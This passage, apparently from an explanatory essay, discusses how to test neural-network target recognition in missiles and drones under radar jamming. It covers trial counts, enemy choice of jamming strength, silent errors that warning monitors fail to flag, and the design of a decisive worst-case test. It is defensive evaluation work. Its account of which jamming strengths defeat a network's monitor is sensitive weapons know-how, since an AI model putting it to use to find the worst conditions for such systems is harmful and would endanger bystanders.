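A tester can instead run 300 trials at every strength. Testing 11 strengths of four types of jamming makes 44 combinations, or 13,200 trials. To have 95% confidence in all 44 limits at once, the tester needs about 675 clean trials for each combination, or 29,700 in total. This is practical in simulation or with recorded data, but not with live missiles, and the result covers only the four types of jamming tested.

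Deliberately choosing test conditions reduces the problem but can't remove it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), on testing AI for the US Air Force, warns that tests cannot cover every potential attack.

### How much an enemy can choose

A test that assumes interference at its most damaging strength may exaggerate the danger. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) criticise research that proposes new attacks on AI without considering whether anyone could carry them out. They want the US Department of Defense to judge such attacks by their feasibility in operations and their likely effects. In their view, enemies often have more practical and effective options than inputs designed to fool a network. According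 to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), many attacks from academic papers may fail in real situations.

The same reasoning applies to the strength of jamming. An enemy has limited power, may not know which sensor or warning threshold a weapon uses, and has little time to experiment during a missile's final approach. Suppose the enemy aims for medium jamming but achieves it only half the time, producing weak and strong jamming a quarter of the time each. Silent errors then fall from 20% to 11.3%, closer to the average of 8.4% than to the worst case.

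The enemy may not want silent errors. A tank crew wants the missile to miss or break off, and in the example strong jamming achieves this best. Under strong jamming, at most 25% of the answers are right, compared with 60% under medium jamming, and almost every error triggers an alarm. The crew would therefore not necessarily choose the jamming strength that is most dangerous to bystanders.

But RAND's argument is weaker for jamming than for carefully altered pictures. Changing a jammer's power requires much less knowledge of the network than designing an input for it. An enemy can also learn from repeated encounters or captured weapons, and if thousands of drones run the same software, one discovery applies to all of them. A crew that wants strong jamming may also produce the dangerous strength by accident because it has only a weak jammer.

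Zhang and colleagues recommend using robust models and combining several sensors to make attacks harder, and having support teams that can quickly detect and respond to new threats. The designer can take these measures without predicting exactly what the enemy will do. They also make any one worst-case figure less final, since the enemy may have to start again after each update. But an update can create a new weak range, so the test has to be repeatable.

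### A test that would decide the matter

The radar and navigation studies each contain part of the evidence that a designer needs.

| Study | What the network identifies | What is new in the test | Warnings about target errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JointHRRP-Net*, main test | Aircraft and jamming | Nothing about the jamming types | Not measured |
| Sun and colleagues | Aircraft | Settings of one jamming type | Not measured |
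| Heublein and colleagues | Interference | Properties such as bandwidth | No targets in the test |
| Liu and colleagues | Jamming | Whole jamming types | No targets in the test |

A decisive test would have the network identify targets under a type of jamming absent from both its training data and the data used to set its warning thresholds. Testers would repeat this with each type left out in turn, because one split can be misleading. A new combination of two known types is probably easier to recognise than something entirely different. Testers would also leave out related types together, such as two versions of the same deception.

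For each type, testers would vary the strength from barely noticeable to overwhelming and state it in physical units, such as the ratio of jamming to signal in decibels. A scale from 1 to 5 can miss the range that matters, as the standard fog test did. In the results from Liu and colleagues, the share of unknown jamming that was flagged rose from 39% to 75% between −8 and 0 dB. Steps of 10 dB could miss most of that rise, so testers would need smaller steps, such as 2 dB. After a first pass, they could add trials around the worst result, then check it on new data in case it arose by chance.

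At each strength of interference, the report would give the share of answers that were wrong, the share of wrong answers that the warning flagged, and the share of right answers that it flagged. Without the last figure, a warning that flagged every answer would look perfect. Some of the frames should contain jamming but no target.

The report would then state the silent-error rate for the worst strength and type of interference alongside the average. The average estimates how the weapon will perform if the test mix matches real use, and the worst rate is the highest an enemy could cause within the tested range. Testers can also compare the network's own confidence with a separate monitor by running both on the same frames, with each set to reject the same share of correct answers. A monitor that lowers the average rate but not the worst would add little protection against an enemy who can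 find the worst condition.
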